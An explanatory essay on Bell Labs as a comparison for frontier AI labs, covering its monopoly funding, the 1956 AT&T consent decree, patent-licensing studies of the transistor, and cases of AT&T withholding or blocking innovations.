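# Bell Labs as a model and a warning for frontier AI labs

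## What Bell Labs was and why AI labs are compared with it

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the research and development arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network until the early 1980s. It opened in New York's Greenwich Village on 1 January 1925, and most of its staff moved to a campus at Murray Hill, New Jersey, in the late 1940s. Its researchers invented the transistor (1947), the electronic switch and amplifier inside every computer and phone. Claude Shannon developed information theory (1948), the mathematics of communication, there, and other researchers created the silicon solar cell (1954) and the Unix operating system (1969). Its scientists have won 11 Nobel Prizes. Bell Labs still exists, much reduced, as part of the Finnish company Nokia.

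Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. People who run, fund or distrust these companies often bring up Bell Labs. Some describe it as a place where very good scientists had money and time, while others describe it as the property of a monopoly that decided what the rest of the country could do with the results. Both descriptions are fair, and much of the disagreement depends on how the business around the laboratory worked.

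### How telephone bills paid for research

AT&T headed a group of companies called the Bell System. Its local operating companies ran the telephone service and collected the bills. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, which built what Bell Labs designed. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one owner controls successive stages of a business, here research, manufacturing and telephone service. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), in 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, and Western Electric made more than 90% of the telecommunications equipment.

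The same paper's revenue figure for the Bell System in 1956 seems to belong to the late 1940s, and its headcount probably does too. The paper gives 598,000 employees and $2.9 billion of operating revenue, or 1% of American GDP. But GDP in 1956 was about $450 billion, which would make $2.9 billion only about 0.65% of it. The 1% is roughly right for 1949, when GDP was about $270 billion. The company was presumably a good deal bigger by 1956. Whichever date is right, AT&T was the largest private corporation in the world by assets.

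The Bell System was a regulated monopoly, a firm that may serve a market alone while public authorities control its prices and duties. A federal commission oversaw interstate calls and state commissions oversaw local ones. Their method was rate-of-return regulation. The regulator adds up the costs that the company reasonably incurs in a year, such as wages, maintenance, depreciation and taxes; call the total C. It then values the capital tied up in the network, B, and settles on a fair rate of return, r. The company may set its telephone rates so as to collect

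R = C + r × B

In an invented example, costs are $4 billion, capital is $10 billion and the allowed return is 6%, so R is $4.6 billion. If the company spends another $50 million a year on hiring physicists and the regulator accepts the expense, C and R both rise by $50 million. Spread over 50 million telephones, that adds a dollar a year to each bill, and the shareholders' return doesn't change. Telephone subscribers couldn't switch to another company, whereas a firm with competitors would risk losing customers if it raised its prices to pay for physics.

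Bell Labs was funded in two ways. The operating companies paid AT&T a fee for central services, and AT&T spent part of it on fundamental research. Western Electric paid Bell Labs to develop the specific equipment it planned to make, and recovered the cost through its prices, which became part of the operating companies' costs and capital. This income did not depend on any single project working out, but it was not fully protected. A regulator could refuse an expense, and between rate reviews the company had to absorb any cost increase itself.

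That let the company pay for a lot of science without knowing what it was for. Harold Arnold, the first head of research, listed fields for his department ranging from metallurgy and magnetism to psychology and meteorology. Much of the output was never used inside the company. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 1934 federal investigation that found Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using 4,225 of them.

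In 1950, by their count, Bell Labs had 6,000 employees. A third were professional scientists and engineers, about 1% of all those in the United States. The journalist Jon Gertner wrote the best-known history of Bell Labs, *The Idea Factory* (2012). His Wall Street Journal essay *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) puts the staff at about 15,000 in the late 1960s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s, when the budget was $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money.

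Telephone customers paid for only part of Bell Labs' work. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner* (2012), Gertner said that military work made up 40% of the budget in some years. Bell Labs worked on radar during the Second World War and later on missile systems such as Nike Zeus, and some of the ideas and materials were then used in civilian products. The government was a large and steady customer, so the telephone monopoly does not deserve all the credit for what Bell Labs achieved.

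The mobile phone is the usual example of what secure funding made possible. Bell Labs engineers first sketched a cellular network in the late 1940s. Such a network divides a city into small areas, each with its own low-power transmitter, so that distant areas can reuse the same frequencies. Technicians began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. It's hard to imagine a company with rivals funding a project for thirty years. But Gertner mentions formidable regulatory hurdles as well as technical ones, so some of that time was spent waiting for permission.

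The ownership that guaranteed the researchers a buyer also shut out other manufacturers, because the operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. This is market foreclosure, the practice of keeping rivals out by controlling something they need, such as customers, connections or technology. A monopolist can also withhold its own invention or tie it to the product it already sells, which Showalter and Edelson call captured innovation. In 1949, the federal government sued AT&T over its hold on the equipment market. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that settles a lawsuit on terms both sides accept, without a finding of guilt. The decree's main remedy was compulsory licensing, a legal duty to let others use one's patents, free or at a reasonable price.

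After that decree made Bell give away its existing patents, the company's own follow-on innovation (new inventions that build on earlier ones, measured by counting the later patents that cite them) fell, but not by much. Watzinger and colleagues think rate-of-return regulation is the most likely reason the drop was small. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which telephone rates pay for the laboratory whether or not the patents earn anything.

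### Gertner's explanation

In Gertner's view, the telephone network gave Bell Labs researchers problems to work on, which money alone could not do. The physicist Arno Penzias, who won a Nobel Prize for work at Bell Labs, told him the network was "a problem-rich environment". Staff had to get a telephone call from New York to London, then make it clearer and cheaper, then handle a million calls a day and bill everyone correctly. They also had to find a sheathing for undersea cables that worms would not chew through. Nobody had built such a system before, so the supply of problems never ran out, and each solution could be tested in practice.

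Bell Labs' managers called something an innovation only if it made a product or service cheaper or better and had reached wide use. By that standard, the transistor was only an invention in December 1947 and became an innovation as manufacturers put it into hearing aids, military equipment, the telephone network, radios and computers. Economists now treat it as a textbook example of a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time, spreads through most of the economy and prompts inventions in many fields. Many people expect the same of AI, which is one reason AI labs are compared with Bell Labs.

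Gertner gives much of the credit to Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became president of Bell Labs in the 1950s. During the Depression, when most universities and companies had no money to hire, Kelly travelled the country making offers to young scientists. He met William Shockley at MIT, rang New York for authorisation and wanted an answer on the spot. Shockley accepted, and later led the transistor group. Kelly expected postwar electronics to be too complicated for physicists alone, so he had them work with chemists, metallurgists and circuit engineers. He also liked people who disagreed about method. He helped design the Murray Hill building, and spread the departments out so that people had to walk past each other.

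In a review of *The Idea Factory*, Narayanamurti (2012) gives an example of theorists and experimenters working together at Bell Labs. John Bardeen, a theorist, had his office in the laboratory of Walter Brattain, an experimenter, and the two were recording data side by side when they discovered transistor action. Narayanamurti also highlights the phrase "circumscribed freedom", meaning that researchers could choose their approach, but within a company that had a telephone system to run.

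Gertner's favourite explanation is the direct route from research to manufacture and use. He illustrates it with the chemist Morris Tanenbaum. Early transistors used germanium, a rare metal that performs badly when hot, and in the early 1950s Tanenbaum was trying to use silicon instead. After months of failure, he succeeded one evening in March 1955 by melting thin aluminium wires through the surface of a small, layered piece of silicon that his metallurgist colleagues had prepared. He wrote in his notebook that night, "It should be a cinch to make." He was already thinking about the factory, because Western Electric would build the transistor and the operating companies would install it.

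If this is right, a company can copy Kelly's hiring and the layout of his corridors fairly cheaply, but it can't easily reproduce a manufacturer and a nationwide network that are bound to take the results.

Gertner acknowledges that luck played a part. Bell Labs was working on electronics just as electronics was taking off, and a war and then a cold war added to its budget. He also reports that John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, could only speculate about why Kelly's generation put so much into "the unknown", including Shannon's mathematics and the early research on solid-state materials. Gertner adds that telephone companies in other countries did not do that kind of work. This comparison deserves more weight than he gives it, because many of those companies were also monopolies, often state-owned, with captive customers and networks full of problems. That structure therefore can't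 have been enough on its own. The managers, the scale or the American military budget must also have mattered, but the history of one laboratory isn't enough to separate their effects.

He also warned in the Physics Today interview that when everyone depends on one laboratory, a mistaken bet on a future technology can waste millions or billions of dollars. Bell Labs spent heavily on the Picturephone, a 1960s video telephone that was clumsy and too expensive, and its managers saw no value in the network that grew into the internet. He thought Bell Labs had been the right model for an immature industry, and that the looser mix of government, universities, companies and venture capital that followed it worked quite well.

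### Who invokes Bell Labs now

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, called the lab a modern-day Bell Labs in a CNBC interview in early 2026. DeepMind has the best claim to the comparison of any frontier lab. It has a very rich parent, it has produced Nobel-winning science (Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins), and Google can put its models straight into existing products. Its funding is also similar to that of Bell Labs. In Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, the economist Noah Smith points out that Google can pay for AI research out of its "quasi-monopoly in search advertising".

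But no commission sets Google's advertising prices to cover the cost of its research, and Google has competitors in AI. Hassabis has described the effect on DeepMind. In April 2026 he said that the lab had sped up over the previous two to three years by going back to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working (The Next Web, *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, 2026). This doesn't flatly contradict the Bell Labs comparison, since Gertner says small groups at Bell Labs sometimes behaved like a start-up with a giant behind them. But Bell Labs was not in this kind of hurry and never had to worry about being a few months late with the mobile phone. In August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind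 CEO role*, reported that the next flagship model was by then months behind its June launch target.

Others use the name for something looser. The news site Quartz describes a wave of ventures that appeal to the great corporate laboratories:

- Episteme, a San Francisco research organisation with backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son.
- Periodic Labs, which took more than 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google and raised over $300 million to build AI systems that run physical experiments.
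- Profluent, which uses AI to design proteins and gene-editing tools. Jeff Bezos led a $106 million investment in it.
- Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic's offering for drug-discovery research.
- The Genesis Mission, a White House plan to unite the Department of Energy's national laboratories for AI-accelerated discovery.

These have little in common with one another, and even less with a telephone company. Claude for Life Sciences is a product for scientists employed elsewhere, so it is an odd thing to compare with a laboratory. The Genesis Mission is government science. Episteme and Periodic Labs do resemble Bell Labs in paying scientists to pursue hard problems, but their money comes from investors, who can lose interest. Quartz likewise criticises business funding in general for favouring short-term applications and measurable returns, and reports that basic research fell from 30% of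 business research and development in 1985 to under 20% in 2015.

Distressed Scientists' newsletter essay *The Next Bell Labs* treats computing power as today's counterpart to AT&T's monopoly income. Only a few organisations can routinely carry out the largest training runs, and according to the essay, most models above regulators' computing thresholds come from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. On this view, a frontier lab resembles Bell Labs because it holds a scarce resource, regardless of how it manages its scientists. Outsiders can partly get around this scarcity because some developers publish open weights, a trained model's numerical parameters, which others can run and modify.

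### Doubts that anyone could repeat it

Smith liked Gertner's book but found that it "grasps at a general theory of collective innovation" without reaching one. Smith's own argument starts from the idea that the benefits of basic discoveries spread beyond the company that makes them. Bell and its inventors kept very little of the value that transistors created, so an ordinary company has little reason to pay for that sort of research. Drawing on work by Ashish Arora and other economists, Smith describes the division of labour that has developed instead, in which universities do the science, start-ups and agencies turn it into inventions, and large firms buy the inventions and sell products. Universities, however, are less good than corporate laboratories were at pursuing technologies with many industrial uses and at putting different disciplines on one problem.

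Ilan Gur, then head of the British research agency ARIA, thinks the conditions that made Bell Labs possible are gone for good. As Noah Smith summarises the argument on his blog Noahpinion, too many well-funded organisations now compete for research talent and discoveries for any one of them to dominate as Bell Labs did. Gur would rather help start-ups do fundamental work, as Moderna and BioNTech did with mRNA vaccines. Smith largely agrees, but worries that start-ups with distant payoffs depend on stock market sentiment. The only way he sees to recreate something like Bell Labs is through another monopoly, a national electricity utility with capped profit margins and a charter requiring it to run an energy laboratory. He calls the idea wacky and doesn't expect it to happen.

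Events at Google in 2026 look a lot like what Gur described. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Dean said that being outside a public company let the team make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. That is close to the freedom people say Bell Labs gave its scientists, but Dean had to leave the rich parent company to get it. Alphabet is still an investor in Discovery Loop and will supply computing power.

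Gertner told Physics Today that Bell Labs had no Silicon Valley to compete with for engineers. That was true for most of its best years, but it still lost people. Gordon Teal left for Texas Instruments, and Shockley left to start a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. Both kept working with transistors, which they could do because AT&T had licensed the patents to outsiders.

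## How Bell's patents were opened to others, and what followed

AT&T licensed the transistor in 1952, four years before the 1956 consent decree. The licences and the decree achieved very different things, but people often merge them and say that the decree forced Bell to release the transistor and that Silicon Valley followed.

### The lawsuit and the transistor licences

On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. It accused them of monopolising telephone equipment through exclusive contracts and by refusing to license patents. For instance, it alleged that Bell had kept its basic vacuum-tube patents from the telegraph industry, which needed them to compete with the telephone. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the government wanted three main things:

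- AT&T would give up Western Electric, which would become three competing companies.
- AT&T would buy its telephone equipment only through competitive bidding.
- Bell would license all its patents at reasonable royalties, on the same terms for everyone.

The case then made little progress for more than two years. During that time, the Patent Office published the two main transistor patents, and Bell had to decide what to do with them.

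Bell decided to teach people how to use its patents. In September 1951 Bell Labs invited military engineers to learn about the transistor, and in April 1952 it held a nine-day symposium for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, report that over 30 companies then took a licence. Each paid a non-refundable advance of $25,000 (about $245,000 in today's money), which Bell credited against future royalties. The royalty was 5% of a transistor's net selling price in 1950 and 2% from 1953. At 5%, the advance covered the first $500,000 of sales, and at 2% the first $1.25 million. Bell charged no royalties on hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on them.

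Some licence buyers were small. One employed Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, and sent him on Bell's course. Sony was a struggling young company when it applied for a licence in 1953. By 1957 it was making a pocket transistor radio that sold over 1.5 million units. Bell also published the symposium material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

Historians cited by Nagler and colleagues think AT&T's managers avoided charging high prices for licenses during an antitrust case because doing so would have drawn attention to their market power. Bell's engineers had their own reason. One of them, Jack Morton, argued that Bell could learn from what other companies did with the transistor. Internal memos from a decade later contain a similar argument, that engineers elsewhere would make the transistor better and cheaper and that Bell would benefit too. The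 memos may reflect hindsight, but Bell did stand to gain from cheap transistors because it had a national network to equip.

### Settling the case

AT&T was meanwhile trying to get rid of the lawsuit. Harold Greene, the federal judge who later presided over AT&T's break-up, reconstructed its efforts in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983). He relied heavily on a 1959 report by a House antitrust subcommittee, which had obtained files from AT&T and the Defense Department. The subcommittee was hostile to the settlement, but much of its evidence came from AT&T's own papers.

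In February 1952 Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help suspend the case until the Korean War ended. Lovett wrote to the Attorney General in March. The subcommittee later found that nobody at the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would interfere with military work. Watzinger and colleagues write that Bell got the suspension, while Greene writes that the Attorney General refused it. The Attorney General's decision made little practical difference, because the court record has no entries from late 1951 until April 1953.

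The Eisenhower administration was more receptive. In June 1953 the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, spoke to AT&T's general counsel at a judicial conference in West Virginia. By the lawyer's account, Brownell wanted to find some way "to get rid of the case", and thought the company could easily pick out a few practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. The lawyer wrote this down the following March, so the wording may not be exact, but it fairly describes what happened next.

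That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T for a memorandum on why the department should want the case to end. AT&T drafted one that looked like the department's own work. A week later Charles Wilson, the new Defense Secretary, sent it to Brownell as a letter with only two minor changes, warning that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". Brownell had good reason to want the department's own view, but the national-security argument he received for keeping AT&T whole was written by AT&T. The argument did have some basis, since Bell ran Sandia, one of the main laboratories for developing nuclear weapons.

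In mid-1954 AT&T gave the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept. The only major one was licensing its patents at reasonable royalties. In December 1955 the department agreed to a decree of that general kind.

Judge Thomas Meaney signed the consent decree on 24 January 1956. Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, confirms this and adds that the court never heard testimony. Stanley Barnes, whom Watzinger and colleagues mistakenly call the presiding judge, headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and signed for the government. He had inherited 144 active antitrust cases and, according to History of Computer Communications, wanted to resolve as many as he could quickly.

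The transcript of the hearing is six pages long. Meaney's only substantive question was whether companies taking a licence would also receive a general explanation of Bell's know-how. The government's side told him they would. AT&T read the decree differently, but its lawyers kept quiet, and the subcommittee's chairman later said their silence was close to deceiving the court. The question mattered because Bell had taught practical know-how at the 1952 symposium, while the decree obliged it to supply only manufacturing drawings and specifications, at a reasonable charge.

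### What the decree required

The company book *Western Electric*, from the 1960s, reprints the decree. Its main terms were:

- **Existing patents.** Bell had to license the patents it already held, free of charge, to anyone who applied. Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents.
- **The three exceptions.** RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse already exchanged patent rights with Bell under agreements from 1932. They had to pay reasonable royalties unless they let Bell use their own patents free.
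- **Later patents.** Anyone could have a licence at a reasonable royalty, and the court would set the figure if the two sides could not agree within 90 days.
- **Limits on business.** AT&T had to stay in regulated communications. Western Electric had to stop making kinds of equipment that the Bell companies did not use. Work for the government was exempt.

To get a free licence, an applicant had to offer Bell licences on its own communications patents, though Bell would pay reasonable royalties for them.

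AT&T kept Western Electric, and the operating companies could still buy from it without competitive bidding. The government therefore got neither of the changes that would have let another manufacturer sell to the Bell companies. It did get more than it had asked for in 1949 on existing patents, which were now free.

In 1959 the House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit and ineffective" as a way of enforcing antitrust law, because AT&T's monopoly of equipment manufacturing would continue. It was also angry that the Justice Department had refused to hand over its files for the investigation, and that the Defense Department had given AT&T copies of everything it gave the subcommittee, a day after AT&T asked. Barnes defended the settlement. He thought confining Bell to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and to stop it from excluding other suppliers.

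### What the free patents did

Barnes and the subcommittee disagreed partly about a prediction, and Watzinger and colleagues tested something close to it. They counted other companies' citations of Bell's patents. Citations still work as a measure when a patent is free to use, because inventors are supposed to cite it anyway.

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so simply counting citations before and after the decree would mislead. Watzinger and colleagues therefore compared each Bell patent with control patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. The researchers used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit began, to make sure that it had not influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these patents with a total of 70,180 controls.

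Their estimates work out as follows, in citations per patent per year:

| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Control patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

If Bell's patents had lost as many citations as the controls, they would have fallen to 0.179 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations per patent a year. They actually received 0.135. The difference of 0.020 is about 17% of 0.115, which gives the headline result of a 17% increase in follow-on innovation. That is only one extra citation a year for every fifty patents, but Bell had thousands of patents, and Watzinger and colleagues put the total at around 1,000 extra citations.

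The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption, that without the decree, citations to the Bell patents and the controls would have moved in step. Nobody can observe this directly, but two findings support it. First, citations to the two groups stayed very close from 1949 to 1954. They separated in 1955, a year before the decree, which makes sense because AT&T had offered compulsory licensing in 1954 and the New York Times reported settlement talks in May 1955. Second, Watzinger and colleagues separately examined RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and ITT, which already shared patents with Bell. These four should also have cited Bell's technology more if it had simply become more fashionable, but they didn't.

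Most of the increase came from young, small companies and individual inventors, who cited Bell's patents 32% more, while everyone else cited them about 6% more. Companies and inventors counted as young and small if their first patent came less than ten years before the citation and they had fewer than ten patents before 1949. The difference makes sense if large firms could already bargain with Bell for a licence and small ones struggled to.

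In telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase, even though about 42% of the freed patents had their main use there. A free patent on telephone equipment is worth little if the main buyer owns a factory and refuses to connect anyone else's equipment. Licensing alone therefore did not end market foreclosure, and on this point the subcommittee was right and Barnes was wrong. A similar decree today would have the same weakness if the patent owner also controlled the customers.

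Foreclosure seems the better explanation for the missing effect among telephone manufacturers, but existing licences could account for part of it. Companies that already had licences from Bell responded less to the decree, so if telephone manufacturers were more likely than others to have one, they would have had less to gain. Western Electric was so dominant, though, that there can't have been many such manufacturers.

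The percentages above come from the 2017 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues give no figures but report the same pattern, a lasting increase in innovation that appeared only outside telecommunications. The later transistor study offers a rough check on the 17%, since it repeats the analysis without the transistor patents and gets almost the same number.

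Citations are an imperfect measure of this. Patent examiners add some of them, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor learned from the earlier patent. Citations also miss companies that used Bell's technology in products without patenting anything. It's also hard to convert citations into a dollar value. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion, an upper limit that assumes none of those inventions would have existed without the free licences.

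### The transistor was already out

The 17% figure provides very little evidence about the transistor, because the sample stops before 1949 and the two main transistor patents came out in 1950 and 1951. Watzinger and colleagues note in their summary that transistor patents don't account for the result.

Nagler and colleagues studied those patents separately, using the 1952 symposium as the dividing line. They collected the patents of everyone who had worked on the transistor at Bell Labs, removed those that wartime secrecy orders had delayed, and found matches for 72 of the rest. They then made the same kind of comparison as before.

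After the licensing began, the transistor patents received 2.02 extra citations, against an average of 1.48 for the control patents. For Bell's other patents after the 1956 decree, the corresponding figures are 0.18 and 1.09. (Nagler and colleagues scale these numbers up to make them readable, so only the ratios mean anything.)

2.02 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 136%

0.18 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 17%

So the increase after the paid licences of 1952 was about eight times as large in percentage terms as the increase after the free licences of 1956. Much of the difference must be due to the transistor itself, which was far more useful to license than the average Bell invention. The transistor also spread further, as one would expect of a general-purpose technology. Citations from other fields of technology rose by about 117% for the transistor patents, but by only 5% for Bell's other patents, which is too little to distinguish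 from zero.

When the decree made the existing transistor patents free, there was no visible further gain. Citations to them dipped a little after 1956, probably because the patents were ageing in a fast-moving field. Other methods show neither a dip nor a new increase, and Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than price. That seems right, but the price was already low by then, and going from a 2% royalty to nothing saved a manufacturer only two cents on each dollar of sales. The earlier cut from 5% to 2% came in 1953, the first year that counts as "after" in the study, so its effect is mixed up with that of the licensing. A much higher royalty might well have deterred people.

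It's also unclear how much the teaching mattered. Companies that had attended a symposium increased their citations about sevenfold, but they were few and presumably already the keenest on transistors. About 60% of the total increase came from companies that had neither attended nor bought one of the first licences. Some of these will have taken licences later, as Sony did, and others may have used only the published patents and the cookbook. Nagler and colleagues think both the teaching and the licences were important, but admit they can't fully separate their effects.

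The bigger difficulty is the control group, because nothing else from those years was much like the transistor. The most cited control patent is one of RCA's for television, which was important but had far fewer uses. Another control is General Electric's patent on a transistor circuit. If the licences made transistors more popular, they probably raised citations to that patent too, which would make the measured effect slightly too small. A more serious worry is that the measured effect is too large. The main transistor patents had been public for only a year or two by 1952, so there is little citation history to match on, and citations might have risen sharply even without the licences as engineers realised what the device could do.

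Nagler and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing citations to the same transistor patents from different groups of companies, which removes the need for a matching invention. IBM, RCA and General Electric already had agreements with Bell, so the new licences changed less for them. Their citations did rise after 1952, which suggests that some of the take-off would have happened anyway, but they rose far less than those of other companies outside telecommunications. The licences therefore very likely had a large effect, even if 136% is too high. Somebody would presumably have invented the integrated circuit without Kilby, and the data can't show whether the licences led to inventions that would never otherwise have existed or to the same inventions a few years sooner.

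Dozens of companies already had licences for the transistor by 1956, so the decree did not release it. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit instead. In a remark that Watzinger and colleagues take from a 2001 book, he called it "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry". He directly connected Bell's liberal licensing with the departures of Teal and Shockley, and traced the growth of Silicon Valley to them. Moore was wrong to say that Teal started Texas Instruments, which already existed when it hired him, but the sequence is otherwise sound.

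Moore's version also assumes that AT&T would not have licensed the transistor so freely if the Justice Department had not been suing it. Neither study tests this assumption, which depends on how historians interpret the managers' motives. Morton and the other engineers had reasons for sharing the transistor that were unrelated to the suit.

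## What monopoly and competition do to a company's research

AT&T could afford to license the transistor cheaply because telephone subscribers had already paid for the research. Most companies have to recover their research spending through sales, and economists have argued since the 1950s that they therefore do too little research. Critics of large technology companies worry instead that a company without serious rivals will do the research and then hold back the results. AT&T's history helps in judging both claims.

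### Why companies do too little research

The economist Richard Nelson made the standard argument in 1959. In simplified form, suppose a project costs K, the knowledge it produces is worth V to society, and the company that pays for it can keep a share s of that value. The company will go ahead only if

s × V > K

Suppose a research project would cost a company $100 million and produce knowledge worth $1 billion, but most of the benefit would go to competitors and other industries, and the company would keep 5%. The company would earn only $50 million, so it wouldn't fund the project, even though society would come out $900 million ahead.

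Some companies can expect to keep more of the value their research creates. A large company can apply an improvement to more sales, and a diversified one is more likely to have a use for an unexpected result, as DuPont did when its chemists discovered nylon. A company protected from competition has less to fear from imitators. AT&T was very large and protected. The 1956 decree confined it to communications, but its network needed many kinds of technology.

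In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this but gave up the idea that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. Studying the transistor for *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962) had changed his mind. Shockley's team had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and explaining why led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. That fits Gertner's view that the telephone network was valuable as a source of problems. A company with hard technical problems will do some basic science just to solve them.

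Large companies have since cut back on research. Ashish Arora and his co-authors (2019) give two main reasons: universities got more public money and the right to profit from licensing their discoveries, and start-ups became a convenient place to buy inventions. Noah Smith, who summarises their work on his blog Noahpinion, adds that antitrust policy has mixed effects on corporate research. Strict enforcement increases competition, which discourages in-house research, while lax enforcement lets large companies buy start-ups instead of doing the work themselves.

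Nelson and Arora wrote about industrial research in general, but their argument extends fairly easily to AI safety. If a lab pays to find a reliable way to catch models that deceive their users, competitors can copy the method once they know about it, and many of the people it protects will never be the lab's customers. One would therefore expect labs to spend less on such work than society would want. The argument is weaker for safety research that also improves the product, such as stopping a model from making things up, because customers will pay for that.

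### The case that monopolists sit on their inventions

In *Captured Innovation*, a 2025 law review article, Reed Showalter and Laura Edelson accept that dominant technology companies do important research. (Showalter is a lawyer in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and Edelson is a professor at Northeastern University.) Dominant companies have spare money and can offer scientists high pay and unusual freedom. But a problem arises when an invention threatens the product that funds the rest of the company.

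A monopolist gains less than a newcomer would from an invention that replaces the monopolist's own product. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist makes $100 million a year from its existing product, and an invention would replace that product and make $120 million a year. The monopolist would gain only $20 million a year by launching it, while a newcomer could gain the whole $120 million.

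From this, Showalter and Edelson conclude that a monopolist will hold back a threatening invention for as long as it can, then release it in a form tied to the old product. In their account, competitors or antitrust enforcers have to force it into wider use. Monopolists do have an incentive to delay, but one that expects somebody else to launch the invention has a good reason to launch first. The theory therefore needs evidence about what companies actually did.

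IBM is one of Showalter and Edelson's cases. Under pressure from rivals, it launched the System/360 family of computers in 1964, and its annual earnings more than doubled in five years. Its president, Thomas Watson Jr., then made it a policy never to announce a technology that would take up more than 25% of production, because the 360 had made nearly all of IBM's existing machines obsolete. The policy is good evidence that success had made IBM more cautious. Facing antitrust suits, IBM later began selling software separately from hardware, and by 1980 packaged software was a $2.7 billion industry. Showalter and Edelson overstate this change when they write that, to their knowledge, no independent American software companies existed in 1968. Their own article mentions one, Applied Data Research, which received the first software patent that year.

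### The telephone cases

The first of the telephone cases concerned a plastic cup, sold by the Hush-A-Phone company, that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece and muffled outside sound. AT&T banned "foreign attachments", and in the 1940s it began threatening to cut off customers who used the cup. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate calls, took seven years to side with AT&T, and an appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. In 1968 the FCC rejected AT&T's ban on the Carterfone, a device that connected telephones to two-way radios for oil workers and ranchers.

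These decisions mattered most for modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines. Bell Labs developed one for the military in 1958, and AT&T put a commercial version on sale in 1959. After the Carterfone ruling, AT&T let customers connect other companies' modems, but only through a "protective device" that it rented to them, which could cost a modem user hundreds of dollars a year. The FCC dropped the requirement in 1975, but AT&T sued, and other companies could not connect freely until 1977. AT&T sold modems throughout this period but made competing ones expensive to use, which is the real complaint behind Showalter and Edelson's description of AT&T as sitting on the modem for almost 20 years.

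Microwave transmission is a similar case, in that AT&T used the technology but objected to anyone else doing so. It had a coast-to-coast microwave route by 1951, although Showalter and Edelson give the impression that it built one line in 1947 and then left the technology alone. In 1963 a small company, MCI, applied to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. The Bell companies told the FCC that there was "no demonstrated need" for it, and the FCC did not approve it until 1969. AT&T then refused to connect MCI to its local networks on reasonable terms. Over a single weekend in April 1974, it had its local companies disconnect MCI's customers, and the FCC ordered it to reconnect them.

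AT&T also missed the internet. A telephone call used a dedicated circuit, for which AT&T charged by the minute. Packet switching undercut this way of charging by breaking data into small chunks so that many users could share a line. Paul Baran, one of the pioneers of packet switching, recalled that AT&T fought it "tooth and nail". In 1971 the government offered to let AT&T run ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, but the company declined because ARPANET didn't fit its business strategy.

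AT&T launched its own packet-switched service, Net 1000, in 1982. It combined data transmission with storage and computing inside the network, but most customers only wanted to connect the computers they already had. It was unreliable, cost several times as much as competing services, and closed in 1986 after AT&T had spent about $1 billion. Net 1000 fits the idea of tying a new technology to the old business quite well. But packet switching came from outside Bell Labs, so AT&T can't have been withholding its own invention. Its refusal in 1971 may even have been lucky, since a company that banned customers from attaching plastic cups to their telephones would probably have run a much more closed internet.

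The clearest example of AT&T withholding an invention is the answering machine. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes how Clarence Hickman built one at Bell Labs in 1934. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people would use the telephone less if they feared being recorded. The same economists' article for general readers, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), adds the mobile phone, which Finns could buy two years before Americans. This example is weaker because AT&T also spent years waiting for regulators. There is much more evidence that AT&T kept other companies' products off its network than that it hid its own.

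### Google and the chatbot

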